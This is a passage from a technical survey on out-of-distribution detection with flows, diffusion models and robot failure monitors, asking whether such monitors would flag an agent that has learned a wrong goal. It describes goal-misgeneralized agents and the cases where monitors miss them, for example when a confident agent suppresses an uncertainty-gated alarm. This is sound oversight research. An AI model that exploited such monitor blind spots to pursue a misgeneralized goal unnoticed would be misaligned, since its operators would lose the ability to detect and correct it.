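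Larger batches help because the standard deviation of an average over $M$ independent inputs is $\sqrt M$ times smaller than that of a single input. But an agent's monitor often has only one observation to score. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a two-sided score of the same kind on single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 for SVHN but fell from 0.621 to 0.458, worse than guessing, for CelebA faces.

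A monitor could pool successive frames, but the test assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent and come from a single source. Successive frames look alike, so ten of them carry less information than ten unrelated images, and a tolerance set on shuffled frames would be too tight and cause extra false alarms. Pooling also shortens the lead time, because when a misplaced coin first comes into view, a window of 25 frames still consists almost entirely of ordinary ones.

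A small change to the example makes the typicality test fail however large the batch. The model is still the standard normal that fits the familiar data perfectly, but the unfamiliar data now has a variance of 0.25 in half of the 3,072 dimensions and 1.75 in the other half. Its average squared distance from the origin is $1536\times0.25+1536\times1.75=3072$, the same as for the familiar data, so its average log-likelihood is also the same. The spread of its log-likelihood is slightly larger, at 49 nats instead of 39, so a tolerance that gives 1% false alarms flags about 4% of the new inputs. Larger batches leave that figure at 4%, because both spreads shrink by the same factor.

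The two distributions are still very different, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 635 nats. But the new data's entropy is lower by the same amount, so the two differences cancel in the log-likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues found near-cancellations with real images. When they trained Glow on CelebA faces, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. The photographs' average log-likelihood was even closer to the model's entropy than that of held-out faces. The result also depended on the type of model. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters, while a VAE trained on the same clothing images flagged 99% of batches of two NotMNIST images.

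### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues attributed the problem to the complexity of the images. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, Glow's likelihood rose. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was −0.9 or stronger. Ranking images by file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from the flow's likelihood.

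They therefore subtract the compressed length from the negative log-likelihood. For an input with $D$ coordinates, both in bits per dimension, the complexity-corrected score is

$$S(x)=-\tfrac1D\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed file divided by $D$. A higher score means a more novel input. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 in compressed form, while a house number costs 2.4 and 2.9. The plain score ranks the photograph as more novel. The corrected scores are −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, which puts them in the right order.

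The score can also be read as a likelihood ratio. A compressor that turns an image into a file of $b$ bits in effect assigns it a probability of $2^{-b}$, so $S$ compares the trained model $p$ with a general-purpose model $p_0$ that covers every kind of image. The average over an unfamiliar distribution $Q$ shows why this helps. The entropy of $Q$ enters both terms and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S]=\tfrac1D\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_0)\bigr],$$

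with the divergences in bits. New data get a high score when the compressor fits them well and the trained model fits them badly.

With the FLIF compressor and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 0.950 for SVHN and 0.863 for CelebA. For traffic signs, it rose from 0.609 to 0.931. It reached 0.736 for CIFAR-100, but some of that apparent success came only from the model not having trained on those images. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training photographs, when it should have been 0.5.

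The formula also shows that the correction fails when the compressor handles the new data badly, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_0)$ is then large and lowers the score. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. They suggest running several compressors and keeping the shortest file for each image, which would probably have avoided this failure. *The Signal in the Noise* notes that a suitable compressor may not exist for data other than images.

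### Training a second model on corrupted data

A general-purpose model can also come from the training data. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) treat every input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content, such as the digit's shape. In an autoregressive model trained on images of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood, so the background largely determined the score.

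To remove its influence, they train a second model with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10 to 20% of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys most of the content and keeps the overall statistics. The new score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta$ marks the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model, and a low value signals novelty. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the content affects the score. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

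They also built a more realistic test with short DNA sequences from bacteria. The familiar data came from ten classes known before 2011, and the unfamiliar data from classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, and its AUROC was 0.626. The likelihood ratio raised this to 0.755, but at 80% recall the false positive rate was still 47%. The new classes genetically closest to the familiar ones were generally the hardest to detect.

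Ren and colleagues tuned the method's settings, including the corruption rate, on stand-in OOD data. They tuned on letters before testing on digits, on grey photographs before testing on house numbers, and on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing on later ones. They report that artificially corrupted data can be used when no better stand-in is available. An operator who wants to detect a wrong goal would need a stand-in for situations where the intended and wrong goals diverge, and random corruption is unlikely to produce one.

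### Adding more measurements

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticised the typicality test for weakening as batches shrink to a single input. They also doubted that the log-likelihood is the most informative number to test. Their density of states estimator records several statistics $T_k$ for each training input, learns how often each value occurs, and scores a new input by

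$$\sum_k \log q_k\bigl(T_k(x)\bigr),$$

where $q_k$ is a smoothed histogram of the $k$-th statistic. A low total means that the combination of values is rare. For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of the transformed input and the volume term.

Looking at the density and volume terms separately helps when an unusually low density and an unusually high volume term add up to an ordinary log-likelihood. It does not help with the half-and-half distribution above. The simplest perfect flow for standard normal data leaves every input unchanged, so its volume term is always zero and the density and log-likelihood statistics are the same number. The sum also treats the statistics as independent. Morningstar and colleagues offer a second version that avoids this assumption by fitting a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the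 training data's statistics.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, paired the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, which they used as a measure of volume. It is the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point (one on a thread, two on a sheet). Simple images tend to have fewer such directions than complex ones. A model can place a very high density on a thread and still give it hardly any probability, because the thread takes up so little volume.

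Their argument uses a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a thin sheet containing 99.9% of the probability, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The other is a distant thread containing the remaining 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. This would explain why a flow can assign high density to images of house numbers but never generate one.

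The resulting detector accepts an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and the model's intrinsic dimension at that point are high. Kamkari and colleagues report that it matched or surpassed the best earlier results obtained with the same flows and diffusion models. The explanation also accounts for the asymmetry, because a model cannot put high density on a region with more dimensions than its training data without also giving that region substantial probability. The model would then generate images from that region.

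But in the two-Gaussian example of the previous section, the model varies equally in all 3,072 directions at every point. The intrinsic dimension never changes, so the paired test would accept the narrower data that a typicality test easily detects. The paired test also takes a lot of computation. For a flow, it requires computing the full matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which *The Signal in the Noise* describes as prohibitive for current, more flexible models.

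### A repair that works without the image

Kim and Yoon turned their noise experiment into a full method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). It uses a second network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to estimate how unfamiliar each image is. The classifier turns each familiar image into a list of features, which the detector stores. For a new image, $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored list. The detector then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed strength, and scores the noisy image by the flow's log-likelihood. Less familiar images get more noise and therefore a lower likelihood.

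They compared this with several of the earlier repairs on ten pairs of datasets, all on single images and with a flow called ResFlow. These are the AUROCs for four of the pairs, with the training data named first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, SVHN | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
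| Complexity-corrected | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SPEM, noise only | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older repairs raise the score on the first pair, the case that made the problem famous. On the last pair, plain likelihood already worked well, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both made it rank most inputs the wrong way round. Typicality lowered the score less there, but it was only slightly better than guessing when a model trained on faces had to detect other photographs.

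In the noise-only version, the flow scores pure noise without the image, and the strength of the noise depends on the similarity $\lambda$. This version did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs, so SPEM's success cannot come from the flow recognising anything in the image. The flow measures the noise's strength, which the classifier's features determine. Similarity alone did at least as well as the noise-only version on all ten pairs. On these benchmarks, the information about content came from the classifier, and the density model added practically nothing.

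Kim and Yoon similarly conclude that entropy outweighs content in flow likelihoods, and they do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. But they argue that the flow can contribute when similarity is a weak signal. To show this, they replaced the real similarities with random values that had an AUROC of about 0.76 alone, and SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the flow in this test had trained on SVHN, where plain likelihood already had an AUROC above 0.99 for the same unfamiliar images, so SPEM did worse than the flow's likelihood alone. Their test on corrupted digits is fairer to the method. SPEM matched or beat similarity on corruptions that change an image's entropy, while similarity did better on geometric changes, which mostly leave entropy alone.

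### Scores from diffusion and flow-matching models

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of a diffusion model's likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels. It adapted an existing correction to these models, proposing a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio.

Another common score is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an input, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this error must be larger on average for unfamiliar data. The inequality behind the argument shows that, on unfamiliar data, a denoiser trained on familiar data does worse than one trained on the unfamiliar data would. It does not show that the denoiser trained on familiar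 data does worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that the second comparison has an extra term. At a given noise level, the average error on unfamiliar data minus the average error on familiar data is

$$\Delta=(V_Q-V_P)+G,\qquad G\ge 0.$$

Here $V_Q$ and $V_P$ are the smallest average errors any denoiser could achieve on the unfamiliar and familiar data, and $G$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. If the unfamiliar data are much easier to denoise, $\Delta$ is negative and the score inverts.

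In the two-Gaussian example, with noise of standard deviation 1, the lowest possible squared error per coordinate is 0.5 for the familiar data and 0.2 for the narrower, unfamiliar data. Using the denoiser that is optimal for the familiar data adds 0.1125 to the error on the unfamiliar data, raising it to 0.3125. This is still well below 0.5, so denoising error favors simple data, as likelihood does.

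EigenScore uses the denoiser's uncertainty. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the score sums the largest eigenvalues of their covariance over several noise levels. Shoushtari and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 5% over the best earlier method and good results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where other diffusion scores overlapped heavily. For a Gaussian model, however, this covariance is the same for every input, so EigenScore could not separate the two distributions in the example. Gaussians are an extreme case, but they show that unfamiliar data does not always make a denoiser more uncertain.

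DUO supplements reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly features inside the network respond to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues report that its average AUROC is about 6 percentage points above that of the strongest competing methods and that it runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. DUO needs no OOD data, but it selects the layer to measure by how clearly each layer responds to rotated and flipped copies of familiar images, and the selected layer may not be the one that responds to a misplaced object.

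*The Signal in the Noise* drops the likelihood. Its method, SITN, uses a continuous normalizing flow trained by flow matching, in which a network learns which direction to move at each point on the way from noise to data. Running the flow backwards should turn a familiar input into Gaussian noise. The coordinates of that noise are independent draws from one normal distribution, so a single image supplies thousands of draws and the detector doesn't need a batch of inputs.

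SITN runs two checks on these draws. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far their distribution departs from a standard normal curve, and a second statistic detects regular patterns across the coordinates. The final score is whichever of the two is more extreme relative to familiar data. This score would catch the half-and-half distribution that the typicality test misses, since its coordinates have the right overall variance but too many values both near zero and far from it. The two checks still cover only some of the ways noise can be abnormal.

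Image benchmarks can also mislead in a simpler way, when a detector responds to blur from resizing. *The Signal in the Noise* recounts how Heng and colleagues tested a diffusion-based detector on CIFAR-10 and the larger CelebA images. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match, the detector responded to the resulting blur and its AUROC was 0.999. When they shrank the CelebA images instead, the AUROC was 0.502.

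### How the scores compare on brain recordings

A benchmark from 2026 avoids this problem by altering familiar recordings in controlled ways. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow-matching model on two-second stretches of electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity that 19 electrodes pick up from the scalp. They then scored held-out recordings against altered copies of the same recordings. Each alteration imitates something that could go wrong in practice, such as a wrong filter setting or electrodes plugged into the wrong sockets. These are some of the AUROCs:

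| Alteration | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Double the sampling rate | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Swap two channels | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Shuffle all channels | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
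| Measure against a different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Likelihood inversion also occurs in recordings, not just images. The first two alterations make the signal smoother, and plain likelihood ranks the smoothed recordings as more familiar than the real ones. Typicality corrects these cases well. It does worse on the shuffled channels, which likelihood already ranked as less familiar, because it also penalises ordinary recordings that are unusually likely. The density of states does only slightly better than typicality on most alterations, despite using extra statistics.

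When two electrodes are swapped, every channel still carries a normal signal and only the arrangement is wrong. Typicality and the density of states then perform close to chance. SITN does better, with an AUROC of 0.754, and it scores highest in every row. On a second EEG dataset, the density of states narrowly beat SITN in two settings. Bomatter and Gouk also helped to develop SITN, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

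They also tested whether the flags would prevent mistakes. A separate classifier, which labels recordings as normal or abnormal, was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered recordings. Mixing in copies with the doubled sampling rate reduced this to 67.5%. When SITN rejected suspicious recordings, with its threshold set for about 1% false alarms, accuracy on the remaining half returned to 80.7%. Among unaltered recordings, however, SITN scores were poor predictors of the classifier's mistakes, except for the most extreme 1%. The classifier's own confidence predicted those mistakes better, but it could barely distinguish altered recordings from unaltered ones.

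## Do density scores warn when an agent loses its competence?

Most of the evidence comes from robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The task succeeds in these demonstrations, so the training data contain few dropped tools or half-folded towels. When such a robot fails, the failure tends to produce unfamiliar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats failure detection as novelty detection. Its detector, FAIL-Detect, needs only successful runs.

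The simplest detectors of this kind score a single observation, such as a camera image, or the features that a neural network extracts from it. Others score a transition, which is the change from one observation to the next after an action, or a longer stretch of the trajectory. This choice limits which failures a detector can find. A single image is enough to reveal blood on a camera lens, but a detector can only find a weak motor by looking at how far an arm moves after a command, and it needs the whole sequence to notice that the right buttons were pressed in the wrong order.

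### Scoring what the robot observes

At each step, FAIL-Detect uses an image encoder to condense the camera images into a list of numbers, called features, and appends the state of the arms and grippers. It computes its main score from the resulting observation $O$, which has 274 numbers in the simpler simulated tasks and 6,732 in one of the real ones.

A flow-matching network then learns from successful demonstrations how to turn observations into noise. In training, it receives points on the straight line between an observation $O$ and a random noise sample $Z$, and learns to predict the direction $Z-O$. For a new observation, the detector takes one full step in the predicted direction and measures the squared length of the result:

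$$\hat Z=O+f_\theta(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\|\hat Z\|^2.$$

Xu and colleagues call this score logpZO because the log-density of $\hat Z$ under a standard normal distribution falls as the squared length of $\hat Z$ grows. The score leaves out the volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also tested the flow's full log-likelihood, which they call lopO.

A single step cannot turn familiar observations into ordinary Gaussian noise, although they expect it to. At the start of the line, the network receives only $O$ and has to predict $Z-O$. Since $Z$ is independent of $O$ and averages zero, the best prediction is $-O$, so a perfectly trained network would give $\hat Z=0$ for every familiar observation. The one-step score therefore measures how badly the network reproduces the observation, which makes it closer to a reconstruction error than to a density. It works to the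 extent that the network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create shifts, they raised a simulated camera by 10 cm during the run, crumpled the real towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or swapped in a green towel. With their main type of policy, they did 1,000 or 2,000 test runs in each simulated setting but only 20 or 50 in each real one. They used successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varied over the course of the task and gave about 5% false alarms.

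They compared logpZO with several alternatives:

- Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful data, and treats copying errors as novelty.
- PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation's features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres.
- STAC checks whether the robot's successive plans agree.

Across two measures of accuracy and eight simulated settings, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and came first in at least nine. Random network distillation was in the top three in 10, STAC in nine and PCA-kmeans in three. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was only about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where guessing gives 50%. Even these figures use the best score for each setting, and an operator could not know beforehand which score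 that would be.

The logpZO score was also among the three fastest in seven of the eight simulated settings. On the nut task without a camera shift, STAC took 352 steps on average to raise an alarm, although a successful run lasted only 151. With a time-varying threshold instead of a fixed one, STAC took 119 steps, and one of its accuracy measures rose from 0.38 to 0.76.

These times count from the start of the run, so they do not give the lead time. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, the alarm came when the nut slipped out of the gripper or when the arms dropped the hammer. An operator would learn of the failure promptly but too late to prevent it.

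With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most scores did worse when the real robot's setting was changed in harmless ways, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures, but the detectors may also have reacted to the changed scene itself. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the changed setting is meant to correct for this, but nobody can do that for a change they have not anticipated. The learned scores also sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images.

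### Scoring what follows from an action

Scores for single observations miss faults like the delayed readings in Mittag and colleagues' moon-lander test. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of novelty for a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent can reach states that it rarely visited in training, or it can act in an environment whose rules have changed, such as one with weaker gravity. To detect both, they train five VAEs to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and raise an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold.

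They tested this on a moon lander, a four-legged walker, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with 2,000 episodes each. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 for rare states and between 0.73 and 0.81 for changed physics or disturbed actions. A detector based on the agent's uncertainty about future reward did about as well on rare states, but its AUROC was only 0.38 to 0.67 for changed physics. An agent can remain confident in the expectations it learned even after the physics changes.

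The guarantee in the title of Prashant and colleagues' paper depends on a strong assumption. They collect reconstruction errors in the training environment and set the threshold above the smallest share $\delta$ of them, which they state guarantees detection of a share $1-\delta$ of OOD transitions. With $\delta=0.05$, however, a single VAE would also flag about 95% of ordinary transitions. It would flag at least that share of novel transitions if their errors tended to be at least as large as ordinary errors. Calibration on ordinary data cannot establish this assumption, and simple novel data can violate it, as they do for other reconstruction scores. Requiring all five VAEs to agree reduces false alarms, which Prashant and colleagues acknowledge are otherwise frequent, but it weakens the guarantee further.

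Some agents already contain a model that predicts transitions. A world model learns how an agent's observations change in response to its actions, and the agent can practise inside it. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use such a model to detect novelty without a hand-set threshold. The model describes the current situation by hidden variables $z$, which it can infer from the current image $x$ and a summary $h$ of the past. Write $p_{hx}$ for its estimate of $z$ from both, $p_h$ for its prediction from the past alone, $p_x$ for its estimate from the image alone, and $p_0$ for its guess with neither. The detector raises an alarm when

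$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{hx}\|p_h)>\mathrm{KL}(p_{hx}\|p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{hx}\|p_x).$$

The left side measures surprise, meaning how much the image changes what the model predicted from the past. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory. In familiar conditions, the past predicts the present well, so the left side stays small. An unfamiliar image can raise the left side, lower the right side, or do both.

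Zollicoffer and colleagues ran 300 episodes in each altered environment. Their detector had a false positive rate of 1% or less in unaltered environments. When the cars in the Atari game Freeway became invisible, it detected the change almost immediately, with an AUROC above 0.99. It took 53 steps to detect that a boxer had been restricted to one arm, with an AUROC of 0.71. It took about 90 to 113 steps to detect changes to the joint damping of a simulated four-legged robot, with an AUROC of about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. A large visual change was thus much easier to detect than a small mechanical one.

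In another experiment, the same researchers disabled the goal square in a small maze and counted only transitions involving this fake goal as truly novel. The detector's accuracy was 0.49. Its first alarm most often came when the agent saw the far side of an open door, which it had never had a reason to look at in training. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised the accuracy to 0.91, but the researchers had to know which gap in its experience to fill. The agent had not learned a wrong goal, but the experiment shows how a harmless novelty can set off the alarm before the relevant one does.

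### A direct comparison on surgical robots

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real da Vinci research robot. Its flow learns what image features to expect four steps later, given four earlier images and the actions in between. Running the flow backwards from the observed features gives a noise vector, whose squared length is the score. This score resembles logpZO, but it measures how well an observation follows from the earlier images and actions.

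The test set had 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the transition score detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. An adapted logpZO detected 61.9% with the same share of false alarms. These are the failures each score detected, for some of the 20 kinds:

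| Failure | Failed runs | logpZO | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the camera | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Needle starts in an unusual place | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Arm movements differ from the commands | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Needle slips in the grip | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Arm drifts sideways with the ring | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Camera image freezes | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ring misses the post | 20 | 13 | 13 |

The images from a frozen camera still look ordinary, but the transition score detects the fault because the picture does not change after the robot commands a movement. A version of the same detector that did not take actions as input found only two of the ten frozen cameras.

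A transition score can miss a scene that is unusual from the start. With a fixed camera, it detected only three of the 20 unusual needle positions, while logpZO detected 19. Each image follows normally from an equally unusual one, and Huang and colleagues suggest that an abnormal history weakens their score. A coin that is in the wrong place from the first frame is the same kind of shift. Overall, the transition score had no advantage with the fixed camera, detecting 46.2% of failures against 47.2% for logpZO.

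The way a detector uses its model also matters. When Huang and colleagues used the same world model's prediction error as the score, wrist-camera detection fell to 19.7%. Using the spread of its predictions detected only 4.1%. Among the detected failures, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so this was again quick detection rather than advance warning. Detection was also higher for deliberately caused failures (98.7%) than for those that arose naturally (87.8%).

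In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for models of movement in a robotic crane. They recorded 240 runs with human operators, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as more of the anomalies are detected. A random signal scored 0.17. With precise motion-capture data, the Mahalanobis distance of single states and actions scored 0.40, while their own method, which combines a world model's prediction errors with an estimate of the crane's mechanical properties, scored 0.93. With noisier camera data, the two scores fell to 0.22 and 0.77. Beddow and colleagues caution that a harmless move to new operating conditions may still cause false alarms.

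Only one of these robot studies reports alarms ahead of a human observer. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) monitored video from a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one world model on successful videos and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. A video that both models predict badly counts as OOD. The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 OOD videos with problems such as glare or blur.

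The system used prediction error in the model's compressed representation and classified about 91% of each group correctly with a 90th-percentile threshold. With a 95th-percentile threshold, it made its decisions an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could identify the outcome. But accuracy on OOD videos at that threshold was only 77%, so the best accuracy and the reported timing come from different thresholds. A person controlled the camera remotely, and the study tests whether a detector can foresee an unusable image, which is easier to define than the failure of a policy.

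### Smooth failures and harmless anomalies

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) distinguish erratic failures from task progression failures, in which a robot acts consistently but does not solve the task. They built a different monitor for each.

STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) detects erratic failures. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples many possible plans at each planning step, measures how much they differ from the previous set where the two overlap, and adds up the differences over the run, so a policy that keeps changing its plans gets a high score. STAC needs no density model of the observations, but sampling 256 plans made it take 1.45 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

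When the failing behaviour was consistent over time, STAC detected fewer than half of the failures. For these cases, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which can interpret images using written instructions, to judge whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 93% of failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. Novelty detection that compared image features raised false alarms by classifying unfamiliar states as failures.

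A vision-language model is not always this useful. Huang and colleagues described the surgical tasks and possible failures to one without training it on those tasks. It detected only about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms on at least 12.5% of the successful runs, depending on the camera. Many of the failures were small slips or drifts, which may be harder to recognise from occasional frames than a robot that has stopped making progress.

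*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system that uses a vision-language model to remove alarms caused by harmless anomalies, such as a fly landing on a table or a person walking past in the background. FIDeL stores the mean and spread of image features for each part of the picture and each moment of the demonstrations. It matches a new image to the most similar moment and scores the remaining difference with a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features.

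They tested the scores on BotFails, a collection of ten tasks such as pouring coffee and sorting screws, and on a robot that solders under its own policy. These AUROCs count every anomaly as a correct detection, including harmless ones:

| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's feature distance | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Full flow likelihood (lopO) | 0.583 | 0.762 |
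| STAC | not tested | 0.536 |

The only true density score from a flow did worse than logpZO in both tests and worse than the simple feature distance. The evidence for novelty detection on robots is therefore stronger than the evidence for normalizing-flow likelihoods.

When Rolland and colleagues counted only real failures as correct detections, the share of non-failure images that FIDeL's detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23% on the soldering task. The semantic filter recovers much of this loss. It gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious area. With the filter, the system had a recall of 85.8% and a false positive rate of 25.2%. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and it cannot catch failures that the detector missed, because it examines only images the detector has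 already flagged.

Rolland and colleagues note that FIDeL can miss actions done in the wrong order, such as button presses. Each image matches some moment in the demonstrations, so none looks unusual. Shah and colleagues' agent, which visits coloured spheres in the wrong order, could escape detection for the same reason.

### Where the match with goal failures breaks down

Erratic failures correspond fairly closely to capability failures, so STAC should stay silent when an agent runs confidently past the coin.

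Task progression failures match goal failures less closely, because they also include some failures of skill. A robot that smoothly lowers a nut beside the rod may have misjudged the distance. Some goal failures also allow visible progress. The agent that keeps gathering shields after the monsters are gone still collects some apples, so a monitor that checks for progress could miss the failure. Agia and colleagues caution that their two categories may not cover every failure.

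A vision-language model can in principle recognise a wrong goal because it has a description of the right one. But if it assesses only progress, it may still warn late, because a CoinRun agent makes real progress until it passes the coin.

Combining novelty with uncertainty could make a monitor more likely to miss a wrong goal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also highly uncertain. In five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures earlier than existing methods and better distinguished them from harmless novelty. But an agent with a wrong goal can be entirely certain of its actions, and the monitor would then suppress a correct alarm from the novelty score.

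In most of the robot tests, the failure itself looks or moves unlike anything in the demonstrations, as when a hammer drops or a needle slips. The detector may therefore still detect the failure even if it missed the change that caused it. This second chance is missing when an agent runs to the wall, because the agent did the same in every training level.

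## Does a shift that changes only the agent's goal look unusual to a density model?

In CoinRun, a novelty detector can react only to the scene. The platforms, enemies, coin and end wall are all familiar, and only the distance between the coin and the wall has changed. A density model can warn of this shift only if it gives a much lower likelihood to familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement.

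### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every practical task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

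The shift that exposes a wrong goal therefore separates features that occurred together in training. In Keys and Chests, another of their environments, an agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key is useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collects all the keys before it opens the remaining chests. The agent saw many keys and chests during training, so only their relative numbers are unusual in the test mazes.

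A short formula shows where the novelty lies. Let $a$ stand for a coin in view and $b$ for open ground ahead. Then

$$\log p(a,b)=\log p(a)+\log p(b)+\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The last term compares how often the two features occur together with how often they would by chance. Coins and open ground are both common in the training data, so the first two terms take ordinary values. Only the last term can produce a warning, so the model must have learned how the features relate as well as what each looks like.

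Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows learn mostly how neighbouring pixels relate. This might be enough to detect the shift in CoinRun, where the coin always stood next to the wall during training, so even a small patch around a moved coin looks different. In Keys and Chests, no small patch is new, so a density model would have to count the objects to detect the shift.

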